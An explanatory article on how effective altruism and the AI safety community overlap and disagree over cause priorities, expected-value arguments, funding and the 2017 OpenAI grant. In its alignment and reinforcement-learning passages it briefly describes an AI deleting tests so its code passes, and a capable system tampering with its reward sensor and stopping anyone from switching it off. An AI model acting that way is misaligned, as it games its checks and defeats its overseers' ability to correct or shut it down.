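# Effective altruism and the disputes among AI safety advocates over strategy, timelines and priorities

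## Effective altruism, AI safety and the questions that divide them

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement whose adherents use evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others, and act on what they find. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates, funders and officials who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The two share people, money and vocabulary, but they began separately and neither is a subset of the other. Most of their members agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but since about 2015 they have disagreed about how much effort AI deserves compared with malaria or factory farming, whether to join the companies that build it, how soon it will become dangerous, and whether anyone should try to stop its development.

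### Two origins

In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", partly in response to a famine in Bangladesh. He asked readers to imagine passing a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that you must wade in, even if it ruins a good suit. Singer held that distance makes no moral difference, so a person who can prevent a death far away at a similarly small cost has the same duty. The argument leaves open where the money would do the most good.

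Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked in finance, belonged to an informal group that was looking for good charities and kept finding that the data did not exist. In 2007 they set up GiveWell to do the research full time. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated that a charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so a professor who kept living like a student could pay for some 42,000 cures over a career. In November 2009 Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. In its first year, 64 people joined and pledged a total of $21 million. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd launched 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Later that year the two projects needed a legal parent organization, and 17 members voted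 to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. They had not intended the name for public use, but it caught on.

The worry about AI has a different source. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He came to fear that machines more intelligent than people would endanger humanity, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger, which most scientists in the field then ignored. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Readers interested in clear thinking and in Yudkowsky's warnings gathered on the group blog Overcoming Bias and later on the forum LessWrong, and became known as the rationalist community. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the subject academic standing. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" argued that any delay in settling space prevents enormous numbers of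 happy lives. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people, drew many effective altruists towards AI safety.

By then the two circles had known each other for years. Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, describes EA as the convergence, between 2008 and 2012, of at least four groups: Yudkowsky's institute and LessWrong; GiveWell and its funders; the Oxford organisations; and Felicifia, an internet forum for utilitarians. A commenter on Kaufman's *When Did EA Start?* (2023) notes that Anna Salamon was explaining GiveWell to Yudkowsky on LessWrong in early 2009. In December 2010 LessWrong hosted a contest for the best explanation of the EA idea, which *How old is the effective altruism movement?* treats as an early sign of a movement. Relations were not always friendly, and in May 2012 Karnofsky published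 a critique of the Singularity Institute. One LessWrong reader, on a personal page titled *Effective altruism*, remembers it becoming the forum's most upvoted post.

A seven-day summit near San Francisco in 2013 brought together staff from GiveWell, Giving What We Can and MIRI, with Singer and Karnofsky among the speakers. The first survey of the movement, a year later, drew 813 self-described members. Global poverty was their most popular cause, and MIRI came fourth among their charities, behind three that GiveWell rated highly. GiveWell had partnered in 2011 with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and from about then it funded work on existential risk as well as health. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

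### Who counts as what

Many people accept one of the labels "effective altruist" and "AI safety advocate" but reject the other, though outsiders often treat them as synonyms. Conflating them has political consequences now that Trump administration officials attack EA by name. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of EA, although The Standard reported in 2026 that Karnofsky is his former roommate and is married to his sister.

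Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions, places the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in a camp of "safetyists", separate from effective altruists. It says effective altruists generally fund AI safety work, while safetyists do the work and campaign in public. This distinction is too simple, because many EA adherents do the research themselves, as Forlini (2026) describes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The guide also places Yudkowsky in the EA camp, though he founded his institute eleven years before the movement had a name.

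Many effective altruists also work on global poverty or farmed animals and have nothing to do with AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has for years received much more money. He gave no figures, but his claim is consistent with the EA Forum history, which reports that longtermism and existential risk together took 34.3% of EA funding in 2022. AI was only part of that share.

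### How effective altruists compare causes

Most donors pick a cause and then look for a good charity within it. Effective altruists try to choose the cause by calculation too, which they call cause prioritisation. Their standard tool, which Open Philanthropy created, has three parts. Importance (also called "scale") is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Tractability (also called "solvability") is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the problem.

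The three multiply. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* sets out the units, here with "good done" in place of utility:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The bracketed terms are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave good done per dollar. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford, conceded in a 2016 talk that the algebra is trivial, but said it helps because people can interpret and measure the pieces more easily than the whole.

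Suppose, for example, that the world spends $10 million a year on a problem, that a 1% increase in spending would solve 0.5% of it, and that each 1% solved adds 10,000 years of healthy life. The increase would cost $100,000 and add 5,000 healthy years, at $20 each. If the world already spent $100 million and the other two figures stayed the same, a 1% increase would cost $1 million and still add 5,000 healthy years, so each would cost ten times as much, or $200.

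The last factor, neglectedness, rests on the economist's idea of diminishing returns, since people take the best opportunities first. In Cotton-Barratt's example, the first book on superintelligence was a big deal, but the 101st would not be. Some problems can be far more neglected than others. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* compares about $300 billion a year spent on global health with less than $100 million spent on tackling factory farming. Because the numbers vary so much, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times the effect, and adds the scores instead of multiplying the factors.

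Tractability probably varies less than importance or neglectedness. According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, one cause can easily be 300 times larger than another, but saying it is 100 times more tractable is a strong claim that needs a special reason, such as the lack of any feasible plan for the other cause. If that is right, importance and neglectedness determine how most causes compare, and effective altruists in the 2010s rated AI risk very highly on both.

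How good it is depends on a moral judgement within the first factor. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its defenders reason that future people matter as much as present ones, that there may be vastly more of them, and that people alive now can affect their lives. A longtermist might fund safeguards against a pandemic in 2100 before funding a hospital today. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A plague that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, as would a worldwide tyranny that never ended. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's people would be horrific, but humanity could recover from it.

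In its scoring table, 80,000 Hours gives a 1% reduction in extinction risk the same score for scale as saving a billion years of healthy life every year, or as ending extreme poverty. The organisation takes a longtermist perspective and warns that these comparisons are extremely uncertain and depend on a person's values. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would give extinction risk a lower score, which would shrink or eliminate AI's lead over malaria.

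Tractability is also uncertain, but for a different reason. Researchers can use past programmes to estimate what malaria spending achieves, but for problems that need new techniques, 80,000 Hours relies on judgement, ideally informed by surveys of experts. It gives a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same score as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. Any cause may be neglected because nobody can do much about it, and an advocate can raise a problem's score by defining it narrowly ("malaria" scores higher than "global health"). The framework also ranks problems rather than projects. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* calls it a heuristic, quoting a warning that outstanding opportunities may lie outside the top causes and poor ones within them.

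### The terms of the argument about AI

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 to examine the beliefs behind its priorities. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls a summary of what his team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He thinks the list has aged well, and it fairly describes what AI safety advocates disagree about.

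Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, such as a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035 of AI that can do any office job. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A ten-year takeoff would give governments time to watch, recover from mistakes and pass laws, while a ten-week takeoff would force them to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand. People who expect a fast takeoff usually expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the next AI systems with less and less human help.

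"Big" refers to the size of the stakes. Whether the outcome is "bad" depends largely on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. If a coding system is told to make a program pass its tests, an aligned system will repair the program, but a misaligned one might delete the tests, which satisfies the instruction and defeats its purpose. AI safety advocates fear the same failure in a system too capable for anyone to correct.

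People summarize all this as p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figure is easy to repeat but hard to interpret, because speakers often leave out the date they have in mind and what they count as doom. Still, it makes some disagreements easier to follow. Somebody at 10% may think careful development is worth the risk because AI could cure diseases, while somebody at 90% will want development to stop.

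### What people do about it

Early effective altruists often planned to earn a lot in finance or technology and give much of it away. From around 2015 the central organisations put less emphasis on this, because billionaires had committed large sums and AI safety in particular needed skilled people more than money. Many members focused instead on which job to take, and AI offered broadly three kinds.

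Technical safety is research on making AI systems aligned, understandable and reliable. A researcher might look inside a model for signs that it is deceiving its users, or build tests for dangerous abilities. The research reduces risk if it produces methods in time, the methods work on very capable systems, and developers use them.

AI governance is work on the laws, standards, treaties and institutions that shape how AI is built and used. It is meant to constrain developers who would ignore safety research, for example through a law that requires outside testing before release. Its success depends on whether governments will enforce such rules and whether anyone knows what the rules should require.

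The third option is to help build the most capable models at a company that takes the danger seriously. Its supporters argue that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for worried people to be among the leaders, where they can study the strongest systems, show rivals that safeguards are affordable and speak to lawmakers with authority. But such a company also does capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI more powerful, whatever its motive, and may push its competitors to go faster. Many EA adherents have nonetheless joined the three companies that dominate these disputes, often in safety jobs: OpenAI, which Elon Musk and others founded in 2015 and which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which the Amodeis co-founded and which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character.

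Whether a move like that helps depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. A safety researcher who takes a post that an equally careful applicant would have filled has almost no counterfactual impact, however useful the work, but the impact could be very large if the other applicant would have approved a dangerous model. The same test applies to grants and to whole companies.

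Several other organizations also come up in these disputes. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, studied existential risk from 2005 until it closed in 2024. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes grants with the long-term future in mind, on a smaller scale than Coefficient Giving. The FTX Foundation, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried launched in 2021, was also a major funder until his exchange collapsed in November 2022.

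## How much of effective altruism's effort should go to AI

Dylan Matthews, a journalist who sympathised with effective altruism, attended the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he credited GiveWell with pushing donors towards evidence and praised effective altruists for taking factory farming seriously. The movement had begun with global poverty, but its members increasingly wanted to fund computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse, which worried him. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He noted that most attendees were white men who worked in technology, and suggested that computer scientists had talked one another into believing that computer science would save the world.

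*No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, a reply on the EA Forum a few months later, disputed his history. It argued that the first people to worry about AI were more often mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and its author had been studying genetics and economics. In any case, the professions of the people who believe an argument are at most a reason to check it carefully. Matthews also objected to the argument itself, and effective altruists have found that objection harder to answer.

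### Tiny probabilities and vast populations

*My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), a blog post of excerpts from Matthews's report, reproduces the reply people tended to give him when he raised doubts at the conference. They granted that the chance of reducing the danger from AI might be minuscule, but thought that working on it still beat fighting poverty. Their reason was that 10⁵² people might live in the future, so even a minuscule improvement in the odds that they exist would be worth more lives than any poverty programme could save.

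This argument uses expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives. Few people object to using this method for ordinary gambles. Matthews doubted that it still works when the probability is almost zero and the possible benefit is almost unlimited.

The population figures come from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the step from peace to 99% is the bigger loss. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much bigger, because it also wipes out everyone who would have lived later. Bostrom then estimates how many people that might be. Suppose Earth stays habitable for another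 billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that somebody reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million

So a reduction too small for anyone to measure would be worth as much as saving 100 million people for certain. Bostrom calls this his most conservative estimate, since it assumes that nobody ever leaves Earth. If people settle other star systems and run human minds on computers, he puts the lower bound at 10⁵² lives. He then allows only a 1% chance that this figure is right, and imagines reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰:

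10⁵² lives × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom gives the answer as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but his own figures produce a result ten billion times larger. The slip doesn't change his conclusion, because both numbers are far larger than the number of people who have ever lived. It does suggest that intuition is little help in checking sums this large.

The calculation also depends on Bostrom's explicit moral assumptions that lives have positive value, that this value adds up, and that it does not matter whether a person already exists or might exist later. From these he derives a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He accepts that there are other moral ends, so he does not present the rule as an absolute principle.

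Matthews answered with a thought experiment in which a wizard says humanity will die out unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply even a minute chance that he is honest by 10⁵² future people, you ought to pay. Bostrom calls this kind of case Pascal's Mugging, after Blaise Pascal's wager that it is rational to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Matthews argued that if this reasoning obliges people to pay the wizard, it can justify almost anything.

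Matthews also objected that people make the probabilities up. If a $1,000 gift to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, reduces the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves an expected 10³⁵ lives, and no other charity comes close. If the reduction has dozens more zeros after the decimal point, the gift saves practically nobody in expectation. The argument for giving depends on knowing which is right, and Matthews did not believe anyone could know.

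Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with rationalists, replied within days in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He counted the zeros in Matthews's smaller number and made it 10⁻⁶⁶. To show what such a number means, he imagined a researcher about to switch on a hostile superintelligence. A tornado snatches him up at that very second, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. A newspaper then lands on his face, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the 2016 election and that he has won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander gave each event a rough probability and multiplied them:

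10⁻¹² × 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁵ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻⁶⁵

Matthews's smaller number would make a donation to MIRI ten times less likely to help than that sequence of events is to happen. Alexander thought nobody could believe this on reflection. He argued that invented numbers are still useful if people check that they are remotely plausible, but that adding zeros until the calculation gives the answer you wanted is a way to avoid learning anything. He warned Matthews that the same habit would equally undermine the case for helping chickens, which Matthews championed. Alexander did not fully follow the arithmetic in his own giving. Less than a third of his donations went to charities that work on existential risk, and he said he could justify this only as a way to stay sane.

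Alexander was right about 10⁻⁶⁶, but his advice helps the wizard, because a person who refuses to use extremely small probabilities has to give the spell a larger chance of working, and then has to pay. His better answer was that the AI risk movement rarely used the argument and did not depend on it. That was true of the movement's leaders but less true of their supporters, since Matthews kept hearing the argument at the conference and Karnofsky had heard it from donors for years.

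Other critics dispute the number of future lives at stake rather than the size of the reduction in risk. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series on how such estimates become inflated, begins with Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives. That figure assumes that humanity, once past the present danger, survives for a billion years. If humanity instead faces a 10% risk of extinction every century, the low end of the 10–20% that Bostrom describes as typical of estimates for this century, it can expect to last only about ten centuries. At a billion lives per century, that is 10¹⁰ lives, and the same tiny reduction in risk is worth about 100 lives instead of 100 million. Pessimism about the future therefore weakens the argument, unless there is reason to think that the danger will pass.

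### The case for people now alive

The argument doesn't depend on the wizard or the billion-year future if the risk is large and only people already alive are counted. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) observed that the usual case for preventing extinction assumes that creating a person who lives happily for 50 years is as good as giving 50 more happy years to someone who exists. Many people reject that assumption because they think morality is about making existing people happy, and that nobody is wronged by never being born. Lewis asked how much preventing extinction would be worth on their view.

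The answer depends on the size of the risk and on how far money can reduce it, as some rough arithmetic shows. About eight billion people are alive, so if AI has a 1% chance of killing them all, the expected loss is 80 million lives, which is enormous compared with other causes. If $1 billion of safety research would reduce the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save an expected 800,000 lives at $1,250 each, a figure donors can compare directly with a malaria charity's cost per life saved. If the same billion achieves only a hundredth as much, each life costs $125,000, and the donor would save more lives by buying bed nets. Bostrom valued a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives, but counting only people alive today, it would save an expected 80.

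This argument doesn't depend on concern for the distant future, which makes it much easier to defend to a voter or a legislator. But it is more sensitive to errors about the risk. Longtermists count so many future people that they can be wrong about the odds by a factor of a thousand and still conclude that AI comes first. An error that large would change the conclusion for someone who counts only living people, so their choice of cause depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, how soon it might come and whether research can prevent it. Holden Karnofsky changed his mind on these same questions.

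### Karnofsky's change of mind

GiveWell (2010) declined to back the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), though it acknowledged that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and regretted that many people laughed at the subject. Karnofsky (2012) explained the refusal at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where he summarised the institute's case as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years somebody may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It would reshape the world to suit whatever goal it had, and nobody would be able to stop it. Almost any goal would be disastrous for humanity, so somebody must work out in advance how to give it a "Friendly" one.

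Karnofsky thought the plan itself was dangerous. He considered a case in which the institute designs a Friendly goal, proves that it is safe, has 100 of the world's most qualified people check the proof, and switches the machine on. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, because a proof can contain an error or prove the wrong thing, and complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

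Karnofsky also saw no reason why an advanced AI had to pursue goals at all. Google Maps scores many routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. He called such software a "tool", as opposed to an "agent", which would work out the best action and carry it out. All the software he knew of could run as a tool, and he thought a very intelligent tool could help researchers solve the safety problem before anyone built an agent. The institute seemed to assume that AGI would be an agent. He accepted that somebody might build an agent anyway in a race for power, but doubted that a person so reckless would apply the institute's theory.

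His remaining objection was that the scenario required a sudden jump to AGI. If specialised systems kept improving gradually, they might change the world so much that theories from 2012 became useless. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or nonsensical.

Karnofsky also had a low opinion of the organisation. He saw few impressive endorsements and few achievements that outsiders could verify, although its supporters considered themselves unusually rational. The institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and broadly agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not clearly answered in writing.

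Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive, because the stakes were so high that a tiny chance of success was enough. He rejected this as Pascal's Mugging, and noted that Yudkowsky and other prominent people at the institute rejected it too. He also believed that the institute's work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase it. This is a problem for the argument from vast future populations, because multiplying by billions of lives magnifies a tiny chance of doing harm as much as a tiny chance of helping. Donors who can't tell which is more likely therefore can't use the size of the future to decide whether to give.

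Karnofsky nevertheless described reducing existential risk as a promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund until better organisations appeared. His later decision to prioritise AI was therefore less of a reversal than it may seem. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters was over how to handle Pascal's Mugging. He made AI a priority without accepting their side of that disagreement.

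On 6 May 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make AI a major priority that year. A companion post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought, with moderate confidence, that there was at least a 10% chance of somebody developing it within 20 years. He was much surer that the chance was at least 1%.

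His case followed the three factors Open Philanthropy applied to every cause. On importance, he expected AI to do more good than harm, but he saw two ways it could cause a global catastrophe. Terrorists or authoritarian governments could misuse it, or a highly capable system could pursue a badly specified goal by unexpected means that its makers failed to catch. He did not think such an accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. On neglectedness, he found a few small organisations working on the risks, most of which had ties to EA and little contact with mainstream AI research. He knew of no private funder on the scale of Elon Musk, who was then focused on OpenAI.

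Tractability had long been his main reservation. He had given weight to the argument that transformative AI was so far off, and would be so unlike existing systems, that research done now would probably be irrelevant to it. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. If the technology had a real chance of arriving within 20 years, it might well resemble existing systems. And after more conversations with people in the field, he believed there were technical problems worth working on whenever it arrived. One such problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. A program that plays a video game, for example, earns its reward by scoring points. A much more capable system outside a game might maximise its reward in a way its designers didn't want, by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward, setting it permanently to the maximum and stopping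 anyone from switching it off.

His 10% was the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The chance that a particular grant prevents a catastrophe is far smaller, because several other things must also be true. Suppose that transformative AI, if it comes, has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that a large research programme has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing this. Multiplying these by 10% gives the programme a five-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is small, but it is about 500 billion times larger than Matthews's 10⁻¹⁷, and with eight billion people alive it saves an expected 40,000 lives. Whether the same case persuades a donor today depends on whether those guesses are reasonable, which people can at least debate using evidence.

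Karnofsky called the decision a risk worth taking and admitted that much of his reasoning was debatable. He was committing senior staff's time more than money, since he was not sure Open Philanthropy would find large grants to make that year. He also worried about doing harm, because he thought publicity about AI risk had already led to crude media coverage, which might provoke premature or counterproductive regulation.

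### The quarrel over what effective altruism is for

The movement Matthews had warned about kept growing. In *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (2022), he described it as more powerful and more idiosyncratic than the one he had met in 2013, and as a target for critics who would have ignored a few philosophers giving away modest incomes. Global poverty had been its members' favourite cause in 2014. By 2025, however, AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups at universities, and some long-standing members had stopped calling themselves effective altruists and said only that they worked on AI safety.

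80,000 Hours made AGI the focus of its strategy in 2025. AGI now usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, a lower bar than the one Karnofsky described in 2012. The decision carried unusual weight because the organisation had taught a generation of effective altruists to compare causes. Supporters of such changes could say that they were being honest, since EA groups had long counted a move into AI as one of their main measures of success. They could argue that it was better to tell newcomers this than to present the choice of cause as an open question when organisers had already chosen the answer.

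Some members thought 80,000 Hours had stopped doing what made it valuable, because comparing problems was central to effective altruism and the organisation now seemed to treat the comparison as finished. They argued that a person with a talent for farmed animal work might still do more good there than in a mediocre AI job, and that newcomers might find errors in the case for AI if asked to examine it. These critics also pointed out that "AI safety" covers work of very unequal importance. An organisation that recruits people by talking about copyright and privacy may fill up with staff who have never thought about extinction. Its leaders may intend to steer them towards larger dangers once it has influence, but by then both staff and leaders may have other priorities.

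The Centre for Effective Altruism instead takes what it calls a "principles-first" approach, promoting EA's way of choosing causes rather than any one cause. On this view, a student group should teach people to ask where they can do the most good, and malaria, farmed animals and AI are all possible answers.

MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, written for a meeting of the movement's organisers and published that October, agreed with the slogan "principles-first" but worried about how people were using it. As AI safety grew, he had met people close to the AI field who tended to see EA as a "legacy movement" that could be left to fade away, and others who wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He feared that in practice the slogan could become an excuse to keep the familiar causes, when the principles required people to look for new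 ones if the world had changed.

His "third way" was for EA to help society as a whole through the arrival of AGI. This includes preventing AI systems from escaping control, but also studying whether a small group could use AI to seize power, how AI-driven persuasion will affect public debate, what character AI systems should have, whether they can be harmed, and who will govern space. He proposed that at least 30% of EA teaching material cover subjects outside AI safety, pandemics, animals and global health. About half of the movement's online debate might concern the transition to a world with AGI, and about 15% of its people might work mainly on the new areas, rising to 30% or more over time. He also wanted work on global health and animals to continue, and said he was not asking everyone to focus entirely on AGI.

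Open Philanthropy put AI near the top of its list in 2016 partly because the field was neglected, and the same reasoning now supported moving some people out of technical safety. MacAskill noted that technical safety had fellowships, institutions and a steady supply of recruits, and that some employers would pay a starting safety researcher around $1 million a year, including shares. Hardly anyone was preparing people to work on the risk of AI-assisted coups. If diminishing returns work as effective altruists believe, a capable newcomer could probably achieve more in that field. But MacAskill conceded that new areas like this one could not yet absorb many people, and he expected most of those interested to pursue other careers until the areas were ready.

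MacAskill also acknowledged that questions about how to govern space look like a distraction to someone who thinks AI systems will very probably take over, since nothing will matter much unless humanity keeps control. He said that some people with much higher estimates of that risk than his nonetheless agreed with him about the wider agenda. He added that if better-than-human AI does not arrive within about ten years, progress may slow down and the wait could be much longer, so he regarded his own focus as a plan for the next five years. That possibility is a good reason to keep people working on malaria and animal welfare, because the value of their work depends much less on when such AI arrives.

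He also wrote that after FTX collapsed, EA's central organisations had become preoccupied with their public image and online debate had withered. He thought effective altruists would be controversial whatever they did, so they might as well say what they believed. By his account, few people in the movement still compared causes, because most were busy with the one they had chosen.

Some members have come to support work on AI without abandoning EA's other causes. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who attended the EA Global conference in New York in October 2026, told AFP that he was sceptical when AI became a major EA cause and found it "a little bit off-putting", but now thinks he was "totally wrong".

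### Where the money goes

The complaint that AI has crowded out everything else is more convincing about attention than about money. Zachary Robinson told AFP in November 2026 that AI gets the most emphasis but global health gets much more money. He said it would be false to equate EA with AI safety.

Funding in 2022 supports part of his claim, since causes other than longtermism and existential risk received 65.7% of the money. But that share included farmed animals and the cost of running the movement, so it does not show that global health received "much more" than AI. A single year's figures also cannot show that the pattern held for many years or lasted until 2026.

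Grants also understate the total effort on AI. A safety researcher's salary at a frontier AI company does not appear in any charity's accounts, whereas a bed net programme gets most of its budget from donors. A movement could spend most of its money on malaria and still send most of its ambitious graduates into AI, which Robinson's claim about money, even if right, does not rule out.

The balance of funding between causes may also shift. MacAskill expected the rising value of AI companies to leave hundreds of people with very large sums to give away, and thought they would probably donate billions of dollars. Many of those donors will have made their fortunes by working on AI and may well favour AI safety, the cause they know. But if AI safety already has plenty of money by then, their donations could do more good in global health.

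## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and the 2023 board crisis

In March 2017, less than a year after making AI a priority, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory. The grant was spread evenly over three years. As part of the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

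OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the bigger proposal. It wanted to work closely with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It reasoned that safety researchers would need somewhere to work and that a leading laboratory could make their worries respectable. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

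Open Philanthropy had not always agreed with OpenAI, which launched in 2015 with a promise to distribute AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the danger from AI, or might increase it if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements and considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with itself. Its test for renewing the grant after three years was whether OpenAI had become a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

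Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers to identify the leading laboratories, and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI, one of the laboratories they identified. No public evidence shows that friendship decided the grant.

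### Had OpenAI started a race?

Scott Alexander objected to OpenAI's plans within days of its launch, in the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He argued that if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, sharing it widely stops anyone from using a monopoly to seize power. But in a fast takeoff, he argued, sharing the research gives the most careless developer the same chance as the most careful.

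The grant revived the argument. Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) objected that OpenAI's existence made an arms race more likely. DeepMind had been well ahead of everyone else, so it could have stopped to check its work before doing anything dangerous. Once it had a close rival, each laboratory had a reason to skip safety checks in case the other got there first. Good intentions would not prevent this, because each team would trust itself more than its competitor. Hoffman thought it more likely, however, that neither laboratory was close to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's attention away from people working on the long-term problem.

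Evidence that has since come out about the founders' motives partly supports Hoffman. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, says the founders distrusted DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and wanted a counterweight to him. Windows Central reports that emails disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI corroborate this. So the founders did set out to compete with DeepMind, but whether DeepMind would otherwise have kept its lead is a guess, since other technology companies also had the money and motive to challenge it.

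Yudkowsky later condemned OpenAI's launch as so harmful that it outweighed everything else its founders had done. The launch came more than a year before the grant, so even if he is right, what difference the grant made is a separate question.

Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy had not got its seat cheaply. Some people thought it had, because the grant added only 3% to the roughly $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI barely needed the money, it must have wanted something else, which he thought was the public approval of a funder whose judgement effective altruists trusted. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Seven months later MIRI received an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine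 Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

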